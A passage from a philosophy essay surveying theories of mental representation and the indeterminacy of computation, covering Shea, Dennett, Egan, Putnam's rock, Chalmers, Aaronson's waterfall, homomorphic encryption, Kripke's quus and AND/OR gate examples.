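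In Shea's example, a rat's place cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat appears to use these connections to work out the shortest route to food. The activation of one cell by another therefore represents that the two places are close together. Honeybees also perform similar dances for similar directions, but the bees that watch do not compare dances. A dance represents where nectar is by correlating with its location, and the structural match between dances and directions plays no part.

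Shea's answer to Swampman uses two machines that come into being by chance. Catcher reliably grabs moving objects, while Misser reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. At first there is no reason to say that Catcher succeeds and Misser fails, since each simply does what it is disposed to do. Once feedback has reinforced catching, a miss counts as a failure, and an inaccurate state can explain it. A swamp creature would therefore start to acquire content soon after it began to learn. (Shea allows that a conscious human duplicate might have content from the start.)

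Shea rejects the proposal that catching flies counts as success for a newly formed frog because it will keep the frog alive. He argues that far too many outputs would help an animal in some possible future, and that future benefits cannot explain why the animal behaves as it does now. On this view, history helps explain success and failure, even though it is not needed to explain movements.

### Patterns and glosses

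Dretske, Fodor, Millikan, Neander and Shea think that states have content whether or not anyone interprets them. Daniel Dennett and Frances Egan tie content more closely to the purposes of people who explain behaviour.

Someone who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent and predicts its behavior from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that such predictions can track something real. His example is the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of squares, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Predicting the grid by tracking gliders takes much less work than updating every square, though a collision may make the prediction wrong. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way gliders are.

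Dennett does not think there is always a precise fact about a state's content. He imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where people use it with local coins of the same size. Accepting a Panamanian coin would have been an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about exactly when the content changed, and he thinks the same is true of frogs and people.

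In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan argues that a computational explanation of the mind describes a real mechanism that computes a mathematical function, and that the mechanism would compute the same function in any surroundings. Saying that it represents edges or flies is a gloss, which researchers add to show how the computation helps the animal in its usual environment. A biologist interested in a frog's diet may say the mechanism represents food, while one studying the frog's vision may say it represents a small dark moving thing, and neither has to be wrong.

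In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that no informational or teleological theory gives mental states contents as precise as people usually assume they have. The disagreement about the frog supports her. According to Shea (2019), she also argues that his account contains an unacknowledged pragmatic element and leaves content with nothing to explain. But the frog case shows only that the content of the frog's state is imprecise. On all the proposals, the state represents something in front of the frog and not, for example, the time of day. This would be surprising if researchers could choose whatever gloss they liked.

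### The sceptics

In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Paul Schweizer goes further than Egan. He agrees that evolution has calibrated animals' inner workings to their surroundings, and that some brains contain maps and other stand-ins for things outside them. But he argues that these structures affect behaviour only through their own physical and formal properties. A program follows its rules whatever its symbols mean, so if the mind is a program, content makes no difference to what it does. Schweizer concludes that content is a gloss added by theorists, and that nobody can be mistaken about what an inner state is "really" about.

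This conclusion is hard to accept in the robot's case. The value of r and the wiring explain every turn of the wheels, but to explain why the robot ends up two units from its charger, we also have to mention that r did not match the robot's position. Schweizer can call this poor calibration, but then there is a fact about what r is calibrated to and whether it is off, which is most of what Shea means by content. For simple states, the two may disagree mainly about whether to call this "content".

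Schweizer's argument is stronger for beliefs. A frog's cell can correlate with flies, but Schweizer sees nothing in the brain or its interactions with the world that could correlate with the proposition that there is no greatest prime number. Causal theories also have trouble explaining beliefs about Santa Claus, who doesn't exist and so can't cause anything. Shea's account doesn't help because it doesn't cover beliefs.

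William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks what a state must do for it to be useful to call it a representation. Many so-called representations only respond to one thing and cause another. A gun's firing pin sets off the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks a cell like the frog's is no different. He accepts that a system represents when it uses an inner model in place of the thing modelled, as a driver uses a map. Shea (2022) responds to a related objection from John Krakauer, who opposes positing representations where they don't seem necessary to explain behaviour.

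Shea replies to the firing pin example that the pin's movements match those of the trigger step by step, so mentioning anything further away adds nothing. The robot, however, reaches the same charger from many starting points and after many disturbances. Unlike a list of sensor readings and wheel movements, a description in terms of the charger captures what all these journeys have in common. The frog is a less clear case, because its tongue does much the same thing every time.

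Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), object to what all these theories start from. They argue that a correlation is not content because, unlike content, it can't be true or false. Adding natural selection gives the frog a proper way to respond to flies, but in their view it still doesn't give the frog a claim about flies that could be false. They think animals can be directed at things without representing them, and that content arises only among creatures that have learned shared practices such as language.

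Shea agrees that correlation alone is not content, and he doesn't try to derive a standard of truth from biology. He counts a state as inaccurate when the condition that usually explains the system's success is absent and its absence explains a failure. Hutto and Myin could reply that this describes a malfunction, not a falsehood. But a flat battery is a malfunction that isn't wrong about anything, whereas r can be wrong in a particular direction and by a particular amount, which an engineer can use to predict where the robot will stop. If being accurate or inaccurate in this sense is enough for representation, the robot has representations. Hutto and Myin require something closer to the truth or falsity of sentences.

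### A unit that responds to dogs

Suppose engineers have trained a neural network to label photographs, and one unit activates strongly for nearly all the dogs and a few of the foxes. The views above would lead a researcher to look for different things.

| View | What to look for | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | A period in which only dogs activated the unit, and training kept it for that reason | Real |
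| Fodor | Foxes activate the unit only because dogs do, and not the reverse | Real |
| Millikan | A history in which later layers used the unit successfully because dogs were present | Real |
| Neander | A history of selection for responding to some feature, perhaps a furry outline | Real |
| Shea | A task stabilised by feedback, and a correlation that directly explains success at it | Real |
| Dennett | Behaviour that is much easier to predict by supposing that the network recognises dogs | Real, but not always precise |
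| Egan | The function the network computes, and a purpose for which "dog" is a helpful label | Convenient |
| Schweizer | The network's formal structure and its calibration | Convenient at most |
| Ramsey | An inner model that the network uses in place of the thing modelled | Absent if the unit only relays a cause |
| Hutto and Myin | Participation in shared practices that have standards of truth | Absent without them |

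The unit has only ever responded to photographs, so even the realists might disagree about whether it represents dogs or pictures of dogs. On Shea's account, the network's content derives from its engineers if it has its task only because they designed it to label photographs. The content could be the network's own if feedback during training stabilised the task, though philosophers dispute whether training counts as the right kind of selection or learning.

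Engineers can test for Fodor's dependence or Ramsey's inner model by examining and altering the finished network. To apply the theories of Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea, they also need to know how the network was produced. A random number generator could, by an enormous coincidence, produce exactly the same weights as a trained network. The resulting network would label every photograph as the trained one does, but it would have no history of training or selection. Shea's swamp creatures acquire content by learning, which this network cannot do while its weights stay fixed. Under his conditions, it would therefore have no content of its own, however accurate its labels were.

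## Whether every physical object runs every program

Shea's account of content requires a system to run an algorithm, and Egan's requires a mechanism to compute a mathematical function. Both assume that there is a fact about what a physical system computes. Hilary Putnam, whose permutation argument challenged reference, also challenged this assumption. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem*). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. If Putnam was right, we learn nothing about a neural network from knowing which automaton it implements, because a rock implements the same one.

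### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is an abstract computation with a limited number of states. The simplest kind has no input or output. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A and runs for seven steps, it goes through ABABABA.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how Putnam matched this automaton to an arbitrary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's total state is its exact physical make-up at a given moment. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in the same total state twice, because changing things around it constantly affect it through radiation and gravity. He also assumed that physical change is continuous, though this assumption matters less.

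Let s₁ be the set of all the total states the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No total state recurs, so the sets don't overlap. Putnam then combined them into two groups:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock is in group a for the first minute, group b for the second, group a again for the third, and so on. If a counts as A and b as B, the rock has gone through ABABABA. Putnam added that these changes are causal. Someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's state in one minute and everything that acted on it from outside could work out that it would be in the other group a minute later. By this standard, the rock implements the automaton, and it also implements any other automaton without inputs, since one can group the minutes differently.

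John Searle argued less formally that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics.

Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, such as that of a certain program. He had once defended this view. If a rock has every such organisation, functionalists have to say it has a mind.

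Lewis could have objected that a and b are not natural groups, since he ranked properties by how natural they are. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out a and b.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's own objection is that Putnam matched only what the rock actually did. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam's imaginary observer can predict the next state only by knowing what will act on the rock during the next minute, and Chalmers thinks the observer shouldn't be allowed to use that information. An automaton may also have states it doesn't enter on a given run. If its rule includes "C leads to D", it must be true that the rock would go into D if it were in C, but Putnam's mapping doesn't assign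 any physical states to C.

Chalmers therefore requires that, for every rule "P leads to Q", if the object were ever in a state that counts as P, it would go into a state that counts as Q. A film of a chess game goes through the same positions as a program that played the game, but would show the same moves whatever the opponent did.

Putnam thought that claims about what would have happened were too vague to help. Chalmers replies that he needs only the kind of regularity that any law of nature involves. Gravity would not be a law if masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

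Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the series of states that an automaton goes through on one particular run. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also starts from mappings over a limited time, and argues that they leave no grounds for attributing consciousness to a system on the basis that it computes. Tim Maudlin's work suggests a reason to think that unrealised possibilities are irrelevant to consciousness. If part of a machine stays idle throughout a run, blocking that part changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this could end an experience.

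That is a serious worry about consciousness, but it is a weaker objection to claims about computation. A calculator whose display is stuck at 12 gives the right answer to 3 × 4, but it isn't multiplying, because it would also give 12 for 3 × 5.

Chalmers's requirement turns out to be easy to meet for automata without inputs. The object needs only a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is a part that stays in whatever position it is put. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on a rock as the dial. Suppose that an automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. One can then assign the states as follows:

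| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the rock never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have been in C and then gone into D, so the rule that C leads to D also holds. With a clock that never runs out, the method works for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

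An automaton's next state can depend on its input, while a clock goes through the same sequence of states whatever the input. Putnam conceded that a rock lacks the right inputs and outputs, but he claimed that anything with them implements the whole automaton. If so, functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave.

Chalmers shows that this is nearly true. He compares a machine that answers 0 to every number with one that checks whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the simple machine also has a dial and a memory that records every input, each sequence of inputs puts it into a different physical state. Each of these states can be mapped to the state the prime-checker would be in after the same inputs. This mapping satisfies all the required conditionals, so the simple machine also counts as checking for primes.

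### Machines with many parts

Chalmers blames this result on treating each state as a single unit. He proposes a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part, like the contents of the cells in a computer's memory. The rules determine each part's next value from the present values of the parts and the input. To implement such an automaton, an object must have a separate physical region for each part. The state of that region alone must determine the part's value, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

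If each part of a program's state must correspond to its own region of the object, accidental implementations are very rare. In Putnam's construction, the object enters new physical states every minute, and we can put each one in whichever group is convenient. But for a program with 100 parts that can each be 0 or 1, we have to sort each region's states into two fixed groups, and those 100 sortings must give the right results for all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) combinations. If we count a region's state as 1 to suit one combination, we must also count it as 1 in the vast number of others where it occurs. An ordinary rock's regions don't influence one another in the way this would require.

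One can still cheat by making every part record everything. Suppose three parts are in states a, b and c, and the input is I. If each part changes to a state that records the whole string abcI, its new state shows what came before, so one can assign it whatever value the automaton requires. But each step makes the records at least three times as long. After 100 steps they are at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. No object that fits in the known universe could do this for many steps.

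Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible and that his conditions would wrongly count it as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define this precisely. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory, so one part of a program doesn't always occupy the same place. But some requirement of this kind is necessary, because if the value of a part could depend on the state of the whole object, anything that implemented the single-unit version of an automaton would also implement the version with many parts.

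### Getting chess moves out of a waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a different reply, about the work needed to use a mapping. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers a waterfall in which the laws of physics take each starting state to a different final state. Suppose s₁ leads to t₁, s₂ to t₂ and s₃ to t₃. Someone who wants the waterfall to compute the function that takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 can label the starting states 1, 2 and 3 and the final states 2, 3 and 1. The same method works for any one-to-one function, including one that encodes good chess moves.

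But to use the waterfall to play chess, someone would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move. To label the final states correctly, they would already have to know the moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is one that plays as well without it, using about the same time and memory. If he is right, the translation does all the computing. He hasn't proved the conjecture, but whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone's interests or point of view.

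Computer scientists already have a rule against translations that solve the problem being translated. They call a problem in a class "complete" if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the translator could itself solve any problem in P, nearly every problem in P would count as complete, because the translator could work out the answer before translating. Computer scientists therefore allow the translator much less power, for example by limiting its working memory to the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson thinks philosophers should likewise call two computations equivalent only if a device too weak to perform either of them could translate between them.

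A sceptic may object that this assumes a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson answers that every computational problem presupposes some encoding. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if numbers always came to us as lists of their prime factors. This is fair, but nobody has chosen an encoding for a waterfall, so the answer works only if ordinary physical descriptions, such as lists of molecules' positions and speeds, are privileged over descriptions in terms of chess.

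### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, is a hard test for the complexity reply. Communications of the ACM reports that the idea was decades old when Craig Gentry published a paper in 2009 that many regard as the proof of concept. The method is still slow. According to Kun's *frequently asked questions about fhe*, a powerful graphics processor could use it in 2025 to recognise faces in images in a few seconds.

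A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 is simple enough to try with small numbers. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, one picks a small random number r and a larger one q and calculates

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, one divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. Let p be 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, and another is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply these numbers:

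712 + 512 = 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 and so means 0

712 × 512 = 364,544, which leaves a remainder of 35 and so means 1

The addition computed "one or the other but not both", and the multiplication computed "and". With a constant 1, these operations are enough to build any logical circuit. Real keys are enormous, but the remainders grow as the calculation goes on, and decryption fails if they get too large. Gentry found a way to refresh the encrypted numbers during the calculation.

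Suppose a computer runs a chess program in this form. Both the position it receives and the move it returns are encrypted. Anyone with the key can read the move, but to everybody else the machine seems to turn random numbers into other random numbers. If someone destroys the key, getting a move out of the machine becomes far harder than working one out from scratch. By Aaronson's test, the machine may then seem to be no more a chess player than the waterfall is.

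That would be a strange result, because nothing in the machine has changed. It follows only if the test requires a translation that somebody can *find*. A fast translation exists even if nobody ever writes it. A short program that divides by 101 and checks the remainder would read the moves correctly, and it is much too simple to play chess. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, the waterfall has no such translation, known or unknown, so a test that requires only that a simple translation exist would separate the machine from the waterfall. The test also has to limit how much information the translator contains, because a large enough table of moves could play chess on its own.

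The encrypted machine also seems to meet Chalmers's conditions. Each bit of the original program has its own encrypted number, which can occupy its own region of memory, and if the bit had been different, the machine would have done what the program requires in that case. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that the encrypted state decrypts to the corresponding state of the original computation at every step. The numbers that mean 1 have nothing obvious in common, and as a group they look as arbitrary as Putnam's odd minutes. This supports Chalmers's decision not to rule out mappings merely because they look unnatural.

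### Minds without a key

Andy Drucker, a former student of Aaronson's, asked what would happen if the encrypted program simulated a brain. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a version in which the only copy of the decryption key is in another galaxy. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a LessWrong post by jessicata (2025), argues that an encrypted mind is probably possible and that it has beliefs even if no key exists.

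The argument assumes that an ordinary computer program can have a mind. If the key is at hand, encryption is just one more layer of software. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, and neither should repeating this until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key then could not immediately affect the machine unless influences travelled faster than light. The assumption about minds is controversial, but the argument works at least as well for chess, where it isn't needed. Whether a machine is working out chess moves shouldn't depend on what happens to a key a light year away.

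jessicata goes on to draw a more surprising conclusion. Nobody could efficiently work out the encrypted mind's beliefs from the physical state of the universe. So either the mind goes beyond what is real, or reality has more computing power than physics, or it contains information that physics leaves out. A commenter on *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* objected that an observer can see a rainbow although it might be impracticable to work out its appearance from the state of every particle. That doesn't show that the physical facts fail to determine the appearance. jessicata answered that any case of this kind raises the same problem.

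The commenter seems to be right that something can determine a fact without making it easy to discover. The prime factors of 1,591 are 37 and 43 whether or not anyone has worked them out, and numbers too large for any computer to factor also have definite prime factors. Similarly, the machine's physical workings could determine what it computes even if that is hard to discover.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, takes the opposite view in a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. She proposes that the universe runs a program if, according to a particular agent's model of the world, physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs. An agent without the decryption key can't predict how the program's outputs relate to the machine's states, so that agent should not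 expect to have experiences inside the encryption. This may be a sensible rule for what an agent should expect, but as an account of what a machine computes, it would allow two people to give different correct answers about the same machine because only one of them had the key.

*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular person. Encrypted data can be ambiguous. With 89 as the key instead of 101, the numbers 712 and 512 mean 0 and 1, their sum means 1 and their product means 0. These answers are also correct, but for different data. The coincidence depends on small numbers and a short calculation. In a realistic scheme, a wrong key would have to leave a suitably small remainder for each of a vast number of encrypted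 bits. Even in the small example, the machine performs the same two operations under either key.

### Restricting the mapping

If any pairing of physical states with abstract ones counts as an implementation, Putnam is right that every physical object runs every program, and saying that something computes tells us almost nothing about it. Adding causal conditions doesn't solve the problem if any mapping between physical and abstract states is still allowed, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a corresponding result for neural networks. Defenders of computation therefore need to restrict the allowed mappings, and to justify the restriction by something other than the fact that it excludes rocks.

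*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a mapping counts only if interventions on the abstract computation have lawful counterparts in the object. If changing a variable from 0 to 1 would alter the program's later states, there must be a physical change that would alter the object's later states to match. A table that matches a rock's states to a program's states after the rock has been observed doesn't meet this condition.

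Measurement provides independent support for such a condition, because unrestricted pairing would make it trivial too. Someone could pair the rock's states in seven successive minutes with the temperatures in Paris on seven successive days and claim that the rock had recorded the weather. Nobody infers that thermometers don't measure temperature. A thermometer would have given a different reading if the air had been warmer, but the rock's states would not have changed to match different weather in Paris.

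Even under a restriction of this kind, an object can implement more than one computation. Chalmers accepts that everything implements a one-state automaton and that most things implement a two-state one. A computer can run several programs at once, and an observer may choose which of them to describe. But Chalmers holds that whether the computer is running a given program is an objective matter.

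## Which function a machine computes

If Chalmers's conditions exclude accidental mappings, a calculator runs its program and a rock does not. People usually make the further claim that the calculator adds. But addition gives an answer for every pair of numbers, and the calculator can handle only some pairs. Its voltages are also not numbers, so someone has to say which voltages go with which numbers. Either problem could leave several functions that fit the same machine equally well.

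### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised the first difficulty about people, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* summarises his argument. Imagine a woman who has never calculated with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that until now she has used "plus" for a different function, quus:

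x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both plus and quus, so they don't show which function she meant. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. The sceptic then asks how she knows that "count" meant counting, and not a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contains 57 or more things.

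Perhaps she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Sanson lists three objections to this in *Rule following*. First, her dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Second, for extremely large numbers, it makes no sense to say that she is disposed to give any particular answer. Third, if the rule is whatever she is disposed to say, she can never make a mistake, and someone who regularly forgot to carry would be following some other rule perfectly.

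### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke rejected the suggestion that a machine does better because its program is built into it, first in a long footnote to the book and again in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one of the lectures. The example is "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product when both numbers are below some number N and zero otherwise. Burgess supposes that N is so large that nobody will ever encounter an input on which the two functions differ. What makes a machine a multiplier and not a nultiplier?

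Giving the right product for every pair of numbers can't be what makes a machine compute multiplication, because no physical machine does this. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, since it has to store only whether to carry a 1. But multiplying longer and longer numbers takes more and more memory. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, but it is an abstract program, and any physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down.

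Kripke's central point is that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running, so we can't identify the program by asking what the machine would return if it didn't malfunction. If it received two inputs above N and returned zero, it would be malfunctioning as a multiplier but working perfectly as a nultiplier. Its physical state doesn't settle which description to use. We rarely notice the problem because the engineers who built our machines can tell us what they intended. There is no one to ask about a machine that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky, and Kripke says a brain is in the same position.

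Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. You can now ask a chatbot, and it will reply that it is multiplying. But a person would give the same answer, and Kripke's sceptic asks what makes "multiplying" mean multiplying when the person says it.

The quus example is a convenient way to present this argument, though Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, thinks Kripke doesn't strictly need it.

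The philosopher James Ross drew a stronger conclusion in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He argued that every physical process fits several incompatible functions and that no further physical fact settles which one it carries out, so no physical process has a determinate logical form. But he believed that human thinking does have such a form. On his view, a person who infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q" is using that rule and not another that has only given the same results so far. Ross concluded that such thinking can't be wholly physical.

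Ross's conclusion follows from his premises, but it is hard to be confident of both premises at once. Kripke's sceptic challenges the determinacy of thought with the same kind of argument that Ross uses against machines. Ross thought that denying the determinacy of thought was self-defeating, because anyone who argues for the denial has to reason in some definite way. A physicalist can answer that people reason well enough if they reliably follow a rule in the cases they meet, even if nothing fixes what the rule requires in infinitely many others.

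### 200 plus 100

A small circuit makes the problem more concrete. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers of eight binary digits each and returns eight digits. Suppose it receives 200 and 100:

11001000 + 01100100 = 1 00101100

The true sum has nine digits. The circuit has room for only eight, so it drops the first 1, which was worth 256, and returns 00101100, which is 44.

A programmer who wanted 300 will say that the adder was adding and made an overflow error. But 44 is correct if the machine adds modulo 256, subtracting 256 from any sum of 256 or more. On a third description, the patterns stand for positive and negative numbers. Programmers often read a pattern that would normally stand for 128 or more as that number minus 256, so 11001000 means −56. Since −56 + 100 = 44, the machine has then done ordinary addition correctly. But on this reading it gives wrong answers for some other sums, such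 as −56 for 100 + 100.

All three descriptions match on which digits go in and come out and on how each part of the circuit affects the others, so Chalmers's conditions don't distinguish between them. They differ only in what the digits stand for and which outputs are mistakes.

The circuit does rule out quus. It accepts only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs, and an engineer could test every one. She could also look for a part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and she would find none. Kripke's argument therefore works only for functions that differ only on inputs outside the machine's range, as multiplication and nultiplication do, or for cases in which someone might dismiss an output as an error. This adder has many cases of the second kind, because 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs have sums that don't fit into eight binary digits.

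### Larger machines, simpler rules and purposes

One reply is that the machine computes addition because it would add larger numbers correctly if it had more stages. Each stage adds two digits and a carry, and passes a carry to the next. With a ninth such stage the machine would return 300, and with infinitely many it would add any two numbers. This reply assumes that the eight-digit limit is not part of what the machine computes, but someone who thinks the machine adds modulo 256 will say that a ninth stage makes it a different machine. The sceptic can also deny that a machine has any dispositions concerning inputs it could never receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stresses that the sceptic is not merely saying that we don't know what these dispositions are.

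Another reply is that a machine computes the simplest function that comes close to matching its outputs, which favours multiplication over nultiplication. Kripke answered that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human standard would itself need interpreting. Followers of David Lewis avoid human standards by appealing to naturalness. Burgess compares their view to cutting a crystal, which splits along one of its own planes even when the cutter's taps are weak and uneven. Similarly, a machine's imperfect behaviour might be enough to select a function if that function is more natural than its rivals, independently of us. Burgess finds it incredible that some functions are more natural than others in this way.

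Even if it is true, it doesn't settle what the 8-bit adder computes. Ordinary addition may be more natural than addition modulo 256, but almost half of the adder's outputs don't match it, whereas all of them match addition modulo 256. Someone who relies on naturalness must also say how many mismatches to allow for the sake of a more natural function.

A third reply is that a machine's purpose determines which function it computes, so it adds if its designers meant it to add. This is a good answer about calculators, but it assumes that the designers' intentions are determinate, which Kripke's sceptic doubts. A history of selection or training could give a machine a purpose without designers. Suppose the adder keeps track of a ship's heading, with a full turn divided into 256 units. A ship on heading 200 that turns by 100 units ends up on heading 44, so a history of successful steering would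 favour modular addition. If the adder instead counts boxes in a warehouse, the total should be 300, and an output of 44 leaves 256 boxes uncounted.

This assumes that the history includes cases in which the candidate functions give different results. An adder that was never given a sum above 255 was never rewarded or penalised for how it handled one. No history includes inputs above N, so selection can't settle whether a machine multiplies or nultiplies unless naturalness or simplicity helps. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that a machine's physical structure alone fixes what it computes, and claims that this view can easily explain miscomputation. But the same circuit makes a mistake in the warehouse and none on the ship, which counts against the view.

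### AND or OR

The second difficulty arises even for a device with only four possible input combinations. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. A voltage between 0.2 and 0.7 counts as low, and one between 1.0 and 1.5 counts as high. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
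|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 1 means true and 0 means false, the third column is the truth table for "and", and the fourth is the one for "or". Each column describes what the gate would do with every possible pair of inputs, so neither fits the gate by coincidence. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

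Two functions are duals if swapping 1 and 0 turns each into the other. "Not" is its own dual, because a circuit that reverses its input does so under either labelling. Each stage of the 8-bit adder also keeps its function. Its sum digit is high when an odd number of its three inputs are high, and its carry is high when at least two are. Both rules still hold if "high" and "low" are exchanged. The whole circuit therefore adds under either labelling if the first carry is one of its inputs. But if an engineer has fixed the first carry at low voltage, that carry is always 1 under the swapped labels, so the machine computes x + y + 1 modulo 256. For example, the voltages that represented inputs of 200 and 100 and an output of 44 now represent inputs of 55 and 155 and an output of 211.

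Functions that are their own duals are rare. They make up 4 of the 16 functions of two truth values, and only 65,536 of the 4,294,967,296 functions of five. Fresco and colleagues use this to answer the suggestion that only tiny circuits have the problem. Engineers don't choose functions at random, and a large circuit such as the adder can avoid the problem, but being large is clearly not enough to avoid it.

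The same thing happens in devices without separate high and low states. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. If the voltages stand for numbers directly, the box adds those numbers. If they stand for the logarithms of numbers, it multiplies the numbers. Inputs of 2 and 3 volts give 5 volts, which in base-10 logarithms means 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. They think both descriptions also fit part of a neuron in the locust's visual system. This neuron responds to objects on a collision course with the locust and usually triggers its escape. A biologist who claims that the neuron multiplies has to find evidence in the structures around it that its signals stand for logarithms.

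### Low, medium and high

In these examples everyone agrees about which voltages belong together, and only the labels are in doubt. The philosopher Oron Shagrir designed a device for which the grouping itself is in doubt. Its inputs and outputs are low, medium or high voltages. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other combination gives a medium one.

In both cases below, 0 stands for the lower group and 1 for the higher. If we group medium with high, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device computes OR. If we group medium with low, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND.

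An obvious response is that the device computes a function with three values, and that each of the other descriptions leaves something out. This fits Gualtiero Piccinini's view that a computing system's task normally uses all the differences to which the system responds. But if the output controls a motor that starts at medium voltage, medium and high have the same effect, and OR seems a better description. If the motor needs high voltage, AND seems better. If these descriptions are right, the device's surroundings help determine what it computes.

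### Content or mechanism

Shagrir thinks content determines which function a machine computes in such cases. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he describes two versions of a robot arm with touch sensors on its left and right sides. Both versions use the same gate, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. In the first, high voltages represent contact, so the output is high when something touches either side, and OR explains what the arm does. In the second, low voltages represent contact, so the output is low only when something touches both sides, and AND explains what the arm does.

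Egan, whose account treats content as a gloss, answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts are enough. The sensors send different voltages in the two versions, and the gate's internal organisation determines how it responds to each voltage. An engineer who has described this doesn't need to add what represents what.

Egan seems right that the wiring explains the arm's movements. But that doesn't quite answer Shagrir, because Egan also says that a mechanism computes a definite mathematical function. Shagrir argues that if the theory leaves out whether the function is AND or OR, the mathematical description is a gloss too.

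Shagrir's own answer is also incomplete. In the version where low means contact, the output is low when there is contact on the left *and* the right, and high when there is no contact on the left *or* none on the right. Both descriptions are true, and the voltages represent the same things in each. To choose AND, one must also decide that contact, rather than its absence, counts as "true".

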